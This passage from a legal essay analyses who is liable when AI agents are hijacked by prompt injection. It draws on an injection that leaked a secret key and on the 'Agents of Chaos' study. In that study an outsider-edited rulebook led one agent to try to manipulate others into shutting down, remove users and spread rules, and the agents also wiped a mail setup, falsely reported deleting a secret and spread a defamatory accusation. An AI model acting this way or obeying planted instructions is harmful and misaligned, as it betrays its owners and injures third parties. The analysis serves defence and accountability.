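The developers who installed the extension have the best excuse of anyone. It came from the company's real account, so they had no obvious sign of tampering. Perhaps some of them left more passwords accessible to an assistant than they needed to, but that is a small fault, and it would be harsh to reduce their compensation for it.

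### Whether one refusal sets a standard

The ambient-code reviewer recognised the injection in 82 seconds, so a victim of some other agent might ask why that agent could not do the same. Courts have accepted arguments of this kind. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. The owners argued that tugs did not generally carry radios, and in fact only one tug company supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still found the owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and available device.

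Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also available, and a $0.39 review was cheap. After February 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that no product on the market could resist a crude injection. A developer that saved money by using a much weaker model to read strangers' text should expect to justify that choice.

However, a model is less consistent than a tug's radio, because it may refuse one injection and obey the next. Claude-based agents refused all four known attempts in this campaign, two at Datadog and two at ambient-code, but an agent that obeyed half of all such injections would still refuse four in a row about one time in 16. The attempts were also rather obvious. Anyone can file a hundred problem reports, and Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, that an attacker who tries 100 times has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once. For Claude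 Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, the figure is 58.4% after only ten tries.

A flaw that Microsoft disclosed in June 2026 shows how little a developer can infer from the refusals. It affected Claude's GitHub integration, which lets projects use Claude to review changes and answer reports. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands from the project's secret keys, but not the tool that reads files. In a laboratory, Microsoft's researchers disguised an injection as a compliance review and got Claude to reveal a secret key in a form that GitHub's leak detection did not recognise. They reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

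A project that chose Claude for its performance in February would still have been vulnerable in April. Responsibility would also have differed between the two cases. At ambient-code, the deployer had ignored the model maker's guidance, and the model made up for it. In Microsoft's test, Anthropic had built both the model and the faulty tool, so even a careful deployer could have lost a key. Anthropic's quick repair counts in its favour, but it would not excuse an earlier loss.

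Given these refusals, it seems fair to hold developers to a higher standard when they choose a model. A developer should have to explain why it used a model that falls for crude tricks, and a model's past refusals shouldn't excuse its developer from taking other precautions.

Microsoft recommends that an agent running automatically in a software project never be able to do all three of these things: read text from strangers, access secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or send messages outside. This rule does not depend on the model's judgment. The ambient-code workflow broke it, and so would the purchasing agent in the quotation case unless a person had to approve its payments to new accounts.

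## Agents of Chaos: a hijacked agent that tries to manipulate others

Hackerbot-claw's operator deliberately aimed an agent at other people's agents. In a laboratory study in February 2026, an outsider persuaded an agent called Ash, which they did not own, to try to manipulate the agents around it. Ash was the downstream agent when it followed the outsider's instructions and the upstream agent when it wrote to other agents.

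### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues ran six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks using them, testing them or trying to break them. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service (Discord), files for long-term memory, and the ability to run code. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The owner was the agent's deployer and also did much of a developer's work by choosing its instructions and tools. Non-owners could talk to the agents but had no such authority.

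The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. The developer Peter Steinberger created it, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Ash used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenClaw shows the model the agent's instruction files on every turn. It also keeps a long-term memory file, and the agent can edit all of these files. If an outsider gets a rule into them, the agent may keep following it long after the conversation ends.

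### The rulebook

A researcher called Negev, who did not own Ash, suggested that the two of them write a "constitution" for running a Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. Negev could still edit the document and so change Ash's rules later without telling Ash.

Negev then added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in a particular way. One holiday only required odd styles of speech, such as pirate slang. Another allowed Ash to send professional emails without permission. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash had to try to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

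When Negev told Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. Negev reworded the rules after each refusal, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Refusing half the time is poor protection against someone who can keep trying. Even if rewording made no difference and each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

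On the test day, Ash sent six manipulative emails to an agent called Flux. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email nuked its own mail client* describes one as an attempt to get Flux to reveal its shutdown procedure. Shapira and colleagues report an attempt but not that Flux shut down, so it probably failed. They don't explain whether Flux recognised the manipulation or ignored the emails for some other reason.

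Negev had more success with a list of banned members and the alleged reasons for their bans, such as violence. When asked to enforce the list, Ash removed several people from the server, including the study's lead author. This was the clearest harm in the case, although an owner could easily reverse it.

Ash also sent the link to a third agent, Jarvis. Other agents had asked about the constitution, but nobody had told Ash to share it, in the chat or in the document. Shapira and colleagues write that this extended the outsider's control to a second agent. That claim seems too strong, because although Ash gave Negev a way to reach Jarvis, the paper does not report that Jarvis adopted the rules or acted on them.

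### When agents refused

The day before Negev proposed the constitution, another researcher asked Ash to post a fake system notice on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (case 12). The notice contained hidden instructions for any agent that read it to send identifying details to an outside address and spread a false alarm about lost data. Ash decoded the hidden text and refused. It also refused more than a dozen requests that relied on fake signs of authority.

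Someone who tested Ash only on 10 February would have concluded that it did not pass on malicious instructions. Its behavior probably changed because the notice looked like an attack, whereas Ash had helped to write the constitution and the harmful rules were added later. Developers therefore need to test whether an agent keeps trusting a document after someone changes it.

In case 15, a researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He told them that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him, but for poor reasons. They asked Andy's Discord account to confirm its identity, although an impostor in control of that account would have given the same answer. Each then treated the other's agreement as further evidence, even though both relied on the same account.

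If Andy really had lost his accounts, the two agents would have turned him away and kept obeying the thief. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof explains the difficulty, since an agent that can check only the account in question can't tell a real theft from a false report of one. An owner can solve this by arranging another way to prove his identity in advance, but not by running a second agent with the same weakness.

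Case 16 is more encouraging. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug recognised the pattern and warned Mira, who promised to refuse such requests in future. However, the researchers found no record of this in Mira's memory files, so Mira might not have kept the promise.

Warnings can also be false. In case 11, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it that an invented man was planning to harm people. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and to others outside it. An agent that readily believes warnings may protect others from an attacker, but it may also help defame an innocent person. Owners could reduce this risk by requiring human approval before an agent accuses anyone by name.

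### How much the study can show

Shapira and colleagues studied whether such failures could happen, not how often they do, and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. According to their project website, Ash featured in eight of the 16 cases, and four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6 and faced different attacks, so the results do not show which model is safer.

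The effect of the constitution is also hard to isolate. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) records that on 11 February, the day Negev proposed it, somebody pretending to be Ash's owner rewrote Ash's memory and renamed the agent Amber. Ash might have been easier or harder to manipulate on an ordinary day.

Some of the evidence came from the agents Doug and Mira, who gave the researchers cleaned-up logs of their own sessions with little help from their owner. That was convenient for a research project, but a court would want logs that the agents under investigation had not edited.

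The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations by letting people who did not trust one another talk to powerful agents. The study is therefore better evidence of what can happen to a careless owner than of how OpenClaw performs when its owner follows the advice.

### Where someone could have stopped it

Nobody in the study deserves blame for the attack, since the researchers had agreed to it. If a stranger did the same to a company's agent, he would be responsible for the shutdown attempts and the removals, which he intended, just as hackerbot-claw's operator was responsible for the break-ins he intended.

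Ash's owner had the best opportunities to prevent the harm. He could have decided who could change Ash's rules. If Ash had saved a fixed copy of the constitution, Negev's later edits would have had no effect until somebody approved a new copy. The owner could also have required Ash to get his approval before removing members. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, Ash managed its own Discord server, so an agent that non-owners could talk to could also remove them.

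If Ash's owner had received a message after the third refusal, he would have known that someone was repeatedly trying to misuse his agent and could have blocked that person. Without such a message, each refusal mainly helped Negev learn what to change.

The framework's developers can point to clear warnings. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority, and OpenClaw does not support sharing an agent among people who distrust each other. The developers advise owners to assume that somebody can manipulate the model and to limit the damage. These warnings are much more specific than ServiceNow's general advice to test an agent's output. The wording dates from after the study, but Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up went against OpenClaw's recommendations.

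The design could be unreasonable even with a clear warning. OpenClaw normally takes no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attacker also got past a separate protection, such as a login or an access rule. That may be a sensible way to sort bug reports, but prompt injection alone can still cause an owner serious loss. OpenClaw could, for example, ask the owner to confirm any lasting rule that came from somebody else. If that were easy to add and did not spoil the product, leaving it out would be hard to defend. A victim would still face the usual difficulties of suing a free, open-source project.

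Moonshot AI's share of the responsibility looks smaller. It could have trained Kimi K2.5 to resist persistent requests better, but it did not know who owned Ash or who could edit the constitution. Its share would be larger if it had promised more resistance than the model had, or had known of a specific weakness and not disclosed it.

Flux's owner could have prevented other agents from shutting Flux down by email. But in the study, the same person owned both Flux and Ash, so he could not blame someone else's carelessness for what Ash did to Flux, just as Google could not blame another company for the agents in its repository. According to Bau Lab, Ash had set Flux up through conversation, which would have given Flux some reason to trust Ash.

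### What an owner owes to other people's agents

Jarvis is a better example of someone else's agent, though its owner in the study was fictional. Suppose a real company owned Jarvis, and Jarvis followed the rulebook and emailed confidential files to strangers. The company would probably have no contract with Ash's owner, so it would avoid the contractual obstacle that the buyer in the quotation case faces when suing its own developer.

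The company could rely on the reasoning in *Dittman* that someone who creates a risk through his own conduct owes a duty of reasonable care. Running an agent that writes to other people's agents creates such a risk. The outsider's wrongdoing would be a weak defence, because the danger of letting strangers rewrite an agent's rules is that one of them may use the agent to harm others. But courts that refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss might reject this one.

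Reasonable care could mean controlling who changes an agent's rules, and requiring approval before the agent sends other agents new rules or instructions to shut down. It can't mean reading every message the agent sends, since that would make the agent pointless. Keeping records of what the agents sent each other would help everyone establish what went wrong.

The duty is strongest once the owner discovers the hijacking, because he can then stop the agent, find out whom it contacted and warn them. Jarvis's owner may not know that the rulebook is malicious, and Ash's owner can explain this in one email. Even an owner who could be excused for being fooled at first would have little excuse for not warning others once he knew.

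Many owners are private individuals who can't be expected to act like security engineers, so it is reasonable to ask less of them. A person who follows the framework's instructions and keeps strangers away from the agent has probably done enough. If even a careful user cannot run the software safely, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed it and chose its default settings. A company that knowingly opens a powerful agent to the public has less reason to expect leniency.

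Jarvis's owner has duties too. An agent should not adopt lasting rules merely because another agent recommends them. If both owners were careless, both could be liable.

### Whether sharing the rulebook was a new act

Under Moore's conditions, Ash's decision to contact Jarvis does not count as a new act that ends the outsider's responsibility, even though he never asked Ash to do it. The reasons are the same as those that prevented the seller's staff from blaming the purchasing agent. Similarly, the mother in *R v Michael* was still guilty even though the poison reached her baby by an unexpected route.

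But the mother intended that baby's death. If the outsider wanted only to disrupt Ash's server and never thought about Jarvis, he did not intend the harm to Jarvis's owner, and on Blomberg's account he would deserve less than full blame for it. He could still be liable for negligence, since an agent is quite likely to share a rulebook on agent behavior when others ask about it. Under the scope-of-risk rule, the sharing is therefore best treated as part of the original wrong.

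Ash's owner, however, could still have prevented harm after failing to keep the outsider from influencing Ash's rules, by stopping Ash from sending those rules elsewhere. A court could find him careless on either point.

The connection between the outsider and the harm weakens as the chain grows. Suppose Jarvis rewrote the rules and passed them to another agent, which then caused a kind of harm that no version of the rulebook had mentioned. A court might decide that this harm was outside the risk the outsider had created. Existing cases don't set a number of steps after which that happens, and looking for one would probably be a mistake.

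### Comparison with the hijacked seller's agent

In variant (b) of the quotation case, where a thief hijacked the seller's agent, the seller is in a similar position to Ash's owner. Neither wanted the harm, but each was responsible for who could influence their agent and what it could send. A second manipulated agent doesn't give either a new excuse, because an agent's excuse does not extend to the people who equipped it.

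In variant (b), the thief's instruction appears in the quotation, so an investigator can look for the same words in the material the seller's agent read. Ash, however, wrote its own emails to Flux, and the outsider supplied only the aim. Somebody who saw only Flux's inbox might conclude that Ash had thought of the attack itself, as the seller's agent does in variant (c). An investigator would need Ash's memory and the earlier versions of the constitution to identify the outsider's part.

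The rulebook also gave the outsider lasting control. A seller might have only minutes to notice that its agent is about to send a bad quotation, but an owner whose agent follows a stranger's rules for days has more chances to notice, so it is harder for him to claim that he could not have known.

### Which questions existing rules answer

Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility for agents as they are currently designed is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable", because agents often try to satisfy whoever is most insistent instead of their owner and cannot reliably verify who is giving them instructions. They also argue that responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when agents influence one another, and they see no established legal doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents.

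"Agents of Chaos" raises the question of fault most directly about case 1, in which Ash wiped its own email setup to protect an outsider's secret. The table applies the rules from earlier cases to the people the paper lists.

| Possible culprit | What existing rules answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The person who asked | Answers for intended harm, even if an agent carried it out | Responsibility for harm that person did not expect |
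| The agent | Cannot be liable, since it is not a legal person | Whether a very capable agent could deserve moral blame |
| The owner | Must usually take reasonable care, and his own carelessness can reduce his compensation | What an ordinary user must do, and whether the duty covers purely financial loss |
| The framework's developers | Cannot escape liability for a careless design just because an outsider exploited it | Whether they owe a duty to users of free software, and how much a warning helps |
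| The model maker | Is not automatically liable whenever its model gives in | How much resistance a careful model maker should achieve |

The law can therefore answer more of the questions in *Agents of Chaos* than the paper suggests, because it does not need to find one person responsible for everything. In *Garcia*, the jury divided fault between the cab company and the attacker, and a court could do the same with an outsider, an owner and a framework's developers. Courts have not yet decided how much care each of them owes, but judges have had to work that out for other new products too.

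The researchers have a stronger case on enforcement. In the identity hijack, the attacker got Ash to accept a false owner just by changing a display name and opening a new private channel. A real attacker could do this anonymously and disappear. An agent's own account may not help either. Ash reported that it had deleted the outsider's secret, but the email was still in its online mailbox, where Ash's owner saw it. Even a good legal claim by Jarvis's owner might fail because nobody could prove who had written the rules.

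## California's AB 316 and harms that involve several companies' agents

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by AB 316, has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI agent acted alone. The seller will want to make this argument in variant (c) of the quotation case, where its agent invented the harmful instruction without anyone telling it to.

### What the statute bars

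Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Hancock (2026), in *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, reads this as covering the whole supply chain, from the model maker to the business that deploys the finished product. In the quotation case, everyone who developed, modified or used either agent would lose this defence.

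Before AB 316, no defendant was known to have won by arguing that its AI was responsible for the harm. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, gives one example of a company that tried. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own mistakes, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the misinformed passenger $812.02.

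Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise the other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". Legislators added this clause on 2 September 2025, after the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved. TechNet also feared that the bill would create strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. The text supports Hancock's reading that it doesn't, because the buyer still has to prove everything it would have had to prove in 2025.

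The barred argument could still reach the jury indirectly. An engineer might testify that the agent's behaviour surprised everyone at the company. A court should allow that testimony because it is relevant to foreseeability, but a jury could easily hear it as "the AI did it". The judge could tell the jury not to treat the agent as the responsible party.

No published ruling seems to have applied the section by early December 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a nonprofit's lawsuit against OpenAI, under California law, over break-ins by OpenAI's agents. That case could produce such a ruling. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model makers.

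### "Another company's agent manipulated ours"

The table applies the section to arguments that the purchasing agent's developer might make.

| The developer's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| Our agent made the payment on its own | Barred |
| The seller's staff planted the instruction | Allowed, as evidence of someone else's fault |
| The seller never tested what its agent wrote to customers | Allowed, for the same reason |
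| Nobody could have foreseen an injection like this | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| A payment check would not have stopped the transfer | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| The seller's agent acted on its own | Probably allowed, but of little use |

The last argument is the hard one. The most natural reading is that a defendant may not blame an AI that it developed, modified or used itself, and the Senate committee's staff described the bill in those terms. The developer did none of these things to the seller's agent. (The buyer arguably "used" that agent by asking it for a quotation, but the buyer is the plaintiff here, and the section restricts only defendants.)

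But the developer gains little from this. It can shift fault only to a "person or entity", and an AI agent is probably neither. If a court assigned 60% of the fault to software, the buyer would have to recover that share from something that owns nothing, which is the result the legislators wanted to prevent. The developer could instead argue that the seller's agent was a superseding cause, but that argument is weak if the developer's carelessness consisted of leaving out the payment check.

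So AB 316 lets a company cite manipulation by another company's agent to argue that the other company was careless. The law matters more to the seller in variant (c) because it removes the seller's most obvious excuse.

### When agents choose one another

The quotation case has only two agents, and it is clear which company each belongs to. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that AB 316 and similar laws assume a single identifiable AI system, but that agents increasingly hand tasks to other companies' agents while they work.

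For example, the purchasing agent might look for another agent to check the supplier's bank details. It picks a verification agent built by a second company, and that agent calls a records agent built by a third. The records agent reads a page that a thief has planted, and the verification agent then confirms the wrong account. No person chose this combination of agents, and the buyer may not know the other two exist. Srinivasan sees difficulties with three legal doctrines.

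Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a sound part is usually not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product, and the assembler is responsible for the whole. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes fixed parts that somebody selected in advance, so a court would have to decide whether the purchasing agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified. It seems fair to say that it did, at least partly, because the developer decided that its agent could recruit unfamiliar agents and could have limited it to an approved list.

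Srinivasan argues that an employer's responsibility for its employees' wrongs depends on someone having authorised the act, and that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, offer a partial answer by treating the user as a principal, a person who delegates work to an agent. A principal can be liable for carelessly selecting or supervising an agent, and neither kind of liability requires an unbroken chain of authority. Gabison and Xian think careless selection fits the user's choice of the original agent, and careless supervision fits what happens once that agent starts choosing others. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the stakes, so an agent that orders building materials needs more than one that books a holiday.

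**Joint wrongdoers.** Courts can hold several careless companies liable for one harm, but the buyer has to show what each contributed. Srinivasan calls this nearly impossible without a record of what the agents told one another. Gabison and Xian expect a different result, because judges who cannot separate the causes tend to hold each party liable for the full harm and may even infer carelessness from the accident itself. In the California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. The buyer could use this reasoning only after showing that every company it sued had been careless, which also takes evidence.

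Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of three companies loses the autonomy defence. This seems mistaken, since each company that developed, modified or used an AI involved in the harm loses the defence. The statute does not specify how to divide the loss among them. The California legislature's staff knew the bill left questions open, and the California Assembly's *AB 316* (2025) calls it a "bold yet incomplete step".

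Herbosch (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. He seems closer to the truth than Srinivasan on doctrine, since courts have often had to stretch old rules to cover new kinds of business. Srinivasan's point about evidence is much harder to answer, because no doctrine helps a buyer who cannot find out which agents were involved.

### The interaction log as evidence

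Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts treat an agent's interaction log as the main evidence. This is a timestamped record of what the user asked, what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what anyone approved. A court would put four questions to the log about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
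3. Was the step within the agent's stated purpose and permissions?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk line, for instance because nobody could reverse it, without confirmation?

In the quotation case, the answer to all four questions is yes. The buyer wanted machine parts, paying was a means of getting them, the agent had permission to pay, and nobody confirmed the irreversible transfer. Yao compares a user like this to a client who hires an independent contractor and lets the contractor choose the methods. Responsibility then falls more on the developer or deployer that let the agent use dangerous methods unchecked.

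Yao applies the same reasoning to a real case. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, an expense he had never authorised.

The scheme works less well for hijacked agents. If the thief's text had told the purchasing agent to email out the buyer's customer records, no chain would connect that step to buying machine parts. Yao would classify it as "autonomous drift", for which the developer is strictly liable. The same weakness in the same agent would therefore lead to strict liability if the thief wanted data but to an inquiry into fault if he wanted money, and it is hard to see why the thief's aim should decide this.

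Yao would also free the user from liability for drift, just as an employer is not liable when an employee abandons work for a purely personal errand. A user sued in California could still argue that they took reasonable care, but not that their agent acted on its own, because AB 316 covers anyone who "used" the AI.

### Records at each handoff

Even a good log covers only one company's agent. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient who receives the wrong medicine after several companies' agents have diagnosed, prescribed and dispensed. Each company can produce a log, but none of the logs shows what passed between the agents. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff, stating which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.

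Such a record would prove that the seller's agent sent the bad instruction to the purchasing agent. It would not show whether the seller's staff wrote the instruction, a thief planted it or the agent generated it on its own. To determine that, a court would need to know what the seller's agent had read beforehand. The seller holds that information and would have a strong motive to destroy it if its staff had planted the instruction.

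Yao proposes that courts hold missing or self-serving logs against whoever controlled them, either by inferring that complete records would have hurt that party's case or by requiring it to prove it wasn't at fault. This should work well against an established company with a lawyer and a reputation. It doesn't help against a seller that has vanished, and it could be harsh on a small business that never knew which records to keep. With a clear legal requirement, small businesses would at least know what to keep.

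Confidentiality is a more serious objection than cost. A million exchanges of 20 kilobytes each would fill only 20 gigabytes, but they would contain prices, bank details and customers' names that thieves would want. Companies could reduce this danger by keeping the full text private and exchanging only a digital fingerprint of each message, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. Each side could then detect an altered record without holding the other's secrets.

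Logs must also include what the agent read, since its own account may omit the cause, as it did in Check Point's experiment.

### Agent identity

Srinivasan's second proposal is a verifiable identity that connects every agent to its developer. She notes that NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. She says that some of the technical groundwork for tracing agents' actions exists, but that there is no legal duty to use it.

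An agent's identity would show the buyer that the verification agent had called on a third company's agent, and whom to sue. But, like a signature on a message, it would not show whether an outsider had determined what the agent wrote. In variant (a), the seller's own staff misused an agent that somebody else may have built properly, so an identity that names only the developer would not show who was at fault. The record should therefore name the deployer as well.

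Verified identity is more useful as a condition of doing business than as a registration requirement, because criminals won't register their agents and nobody can force them to when they run free software on their own computers. A purchasing agent could refuse to pay through any agent without a verified company behind it, so an anonymous thief would have to hijack an agent that has one.

### A rule for dividing responsibility

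Srinivasan's last proposal is that legislators decide how to divide responsibility among developers whose agents worked together without a human's approval. Her three options are to hold each developer liable for all the harm, divide liability by fault, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

The presumption would give the buyer one obvious company to sue. It would also encourage that company to choose its agent's helpers carefully and keep the records it would need to rebut the presumption. Gabison and Xian object that if only the coordinator is liable, the makers of the other agents have no reason to improve them. Letting the coordinator's developer recover money from those makers would partly solve this, if the developer can identify them and they can pay.

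The presumption suits the bank-details example, where one agent recruited the others. It is a poor fit for the original quotation case, where the two agents represent opposing sides of a sale and neither coordinates the other. The purchasing agent did start the exchange, but it would be perverse to presume its developer responsible for a dishonest seller's trick. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the message board during the Hugging Face breach also had no coordinator. Gabison and Xian had limited their analysis to systems of up to tens of agents because they did not expect much larger ones to become practical soon.

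### Who pays the $40,000

Suppose that in variant (c) a jury finds the seller 60% at fault for setting aggressive sales targets and never testing its agent's messages. It finds the purchasing agent's developer 30% at fault for omitting the payment check, and the buyer 10% at fault for giving the agent unlimited access to its account. The buyer's share of the fault reduces its claim from $40,000 to $36,000.

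Under *several* liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under *joint and several* liability, the buyer can collect the whole $36,000 from either defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other. Some states instead divide any uncollectible share among everyone else at fault, including the victim.

| Situation | Rule | Seller pays | Developer pays | Buyer bears |
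|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | Either kind of liability | $24,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Seller is insolvent | Joint and several | $0 | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| Seller is insolvent | Several | $0 | $12,000 | $28,000 |
| Seller is insolvent | Redistribution | $0 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

If both companies can pay, the choice of rule affects who has to seek payment from whom, but not who finally bears the loss. If the seller is insolvent, the choice determines how $24,000 of the loss is divided between the developer and the buyer. Joint and several liability looks harsh on a developer that was 30% at fault and pays 90% of the loss, but several liability makes a buyer that was 10% at fault bear 70% of it. Redistribution seems the fairest of the three because it divides the loss between the developer and the buyer in the same three-to-one ratio as their fault.

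California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, and uses several liability only for harms such as pain and suffering. The Assembly's staff analysis is misleading on this point. In its example, a driverless car injures a pedestrian, who sues the maker of the navigation software. The analysis suggests that the car maker's fault would reduce what the pedestrian recovers, but the pedestrian could collect the full amount of the medical bills from the software company, which would then have to pursue the car maker.

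If the seller's staff planted the instruction on purpose, as in variant (a), the seller would probably owe the full $40,000. Courts generally don't let a deliberate wrongdoer pay less because the victim was careless.

### When the attacker is unknown

In variant (b), a thief hijacked the seller's agent and disappeared. Suppose the jury gives the thief 60% of the fault, the seller and the developer 15% each, and the buyer 10%. Under joint and several liability, the two companies owe $36,000 between them and end up paying $18,000 each. Under several liability, they pay only $6,000 each, and the buyer bears $28,000.

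States differ on whether a jury may assign fault to someone it cannot identify. If the jury must leave out the thief and divide the whole loss among the other three in the same proportions, the companies pay $15,000 each and the buyer bears $10,000. Assigning fault to the thief therefore reduces the buyer's loss under joint and several liability but increases it under several liability.

Under the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment, someone who is liable for failing to protect a victim from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share, even where several liability is the norm. The developer could then owe up to $30,000, its own $6,000 plus the thief's $24,000. By the same logic as in *Dittman*, it would make little sense to require a payment check because of the risk of theft and then reduce the developer's liability because a theft occurred.

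These rules don't help a victim if every company at fault is insolvent. Yao accepts that his framework cannot compensate such victims and points to compulsory insurance or a public fund. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts in Washington discussed insurance for catastrophes, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents. A $40,000 theft is more a matter for ordinary business insurance.

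### Purely financial loss

These sums hold only if the buyer can sue for negligence. AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new right to sue, so the usual limits on claims for purely financial loss still apply. California courts generally require a special relationship between the parties for such claims. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby but had suffered no injury or property damage.

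The buyer has a reasonable argument that the seller owed it a duty, because the seller's agent addressed the quotation to this particular customer. The argument is weaker against the company behind the records agent in the longer chain, which had never heard of the buyer. Better records therefore cannot fully protect the buyer when agents choose one another at run time, because it might prove exactly which company was careless and still find that this company owed it no duty.

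Against its own developer, the buyer will usually have to rely on the contract.

### What contracts can change

Companies can sign contracts that replace the jury's percentages with their own division of liability between themselves. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects customers to demand that vendors reimburse them for an agent's unauthorised acts, and vendors to disclaim liability, cap it, or insist that a person oversee the agent. According to Dickinson Wright, one major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

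A liability cap can matter more than any rule for dividing liability. Suppose the developer's terms limit its liability to the $5,000 the buyer paid in annual fees, and a court enforces them. The buyer can still recover its $36,000 by suing the seller if the seller is solvent. Otherwise, the buyer recovers $5,000 and bears $35,000, even in a state with joint and several liability. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, and the AI LEAD Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, addresses "unconscionable liability limitations".

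Such terms do not stop outsiders, like a customer whose bank details the agent gave away, from suing the buyer, the developer or both. The vendor may have promised to reimburse the buyer, but Observer points out that this promise does not stop the lawsuit and almost certainly has a limit.

The sale may give the buyer a better claim than negligence does. Laws in nearly every US state let software make a binding contract without human review, so the buyer may have validly ordered the parts. If its money went to the wrong account, the seller could demand payment again. The buyer would answer that it paid where the seller's own agent told it to. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business is bound by its representative's actions if it led others to reasonably believe the representative had permission. If the buyer wins on this point, it owes nothing more and the seller must deliver the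 parts, whether or not anyone was careless.

The seller could argue that no reasonable customer relies on a payment instruction hidden where only a machine would read it. That argument has some merit if the quotation's visible text gave the correct account number, but much less if the wrong number was visible.

Gabison and Xian recommend that the providers of cooperating agents settle liability among themselves by contract, because courts struggle to measure each one's contribution. Providers whose agents first meet during a task have no such contract. A marketplace where agents find one another could supply one by requiring every company to accept the same rules on fraud losses before its agent can trade, much as card networks do with banks and shops.

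## The EU Product Liability Directive: defective products and third-party acts

In the quotation case, a developer's standard terms could leave the buyer with most of its loss. Consumers in Europe will soon have a claim that no contract can take away, under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). A directive is an EU law that sets out what member states' own laws must achieve. This one replaces a 1985 directive on defective products.

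Under Article 4(1), software is a product. According to Recital 13, this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Recitals are the numbered explanations before a directive's articles, and courts use them to interpret the articles. Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for the damage its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Under Article 15, the manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

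The Directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules continued to apply to products released before that date, so neither covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

An AI assistant released earlier stays under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification may bring an older product under the new ones. If a manufacturer gave an assistant that only answered questions the power to delete files, the change would probably count as a substantial modification, unless the manufacturer had foreseen it in the original risk assessment.

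### A shop's agent and a consumer's assistant

Suppose a consumer subscribes to an AI assistant that handles her email, shopping and files. She asks it when her new lamp will arrive, and it forwards the question to the shop's agent. That agent has read a customer review in which a vandal planted an instruction, and it passes the instruction to the assistant, which then deletes her personal files, including ten years of family photographs. Different software companies made the assistant and the shop's agent.

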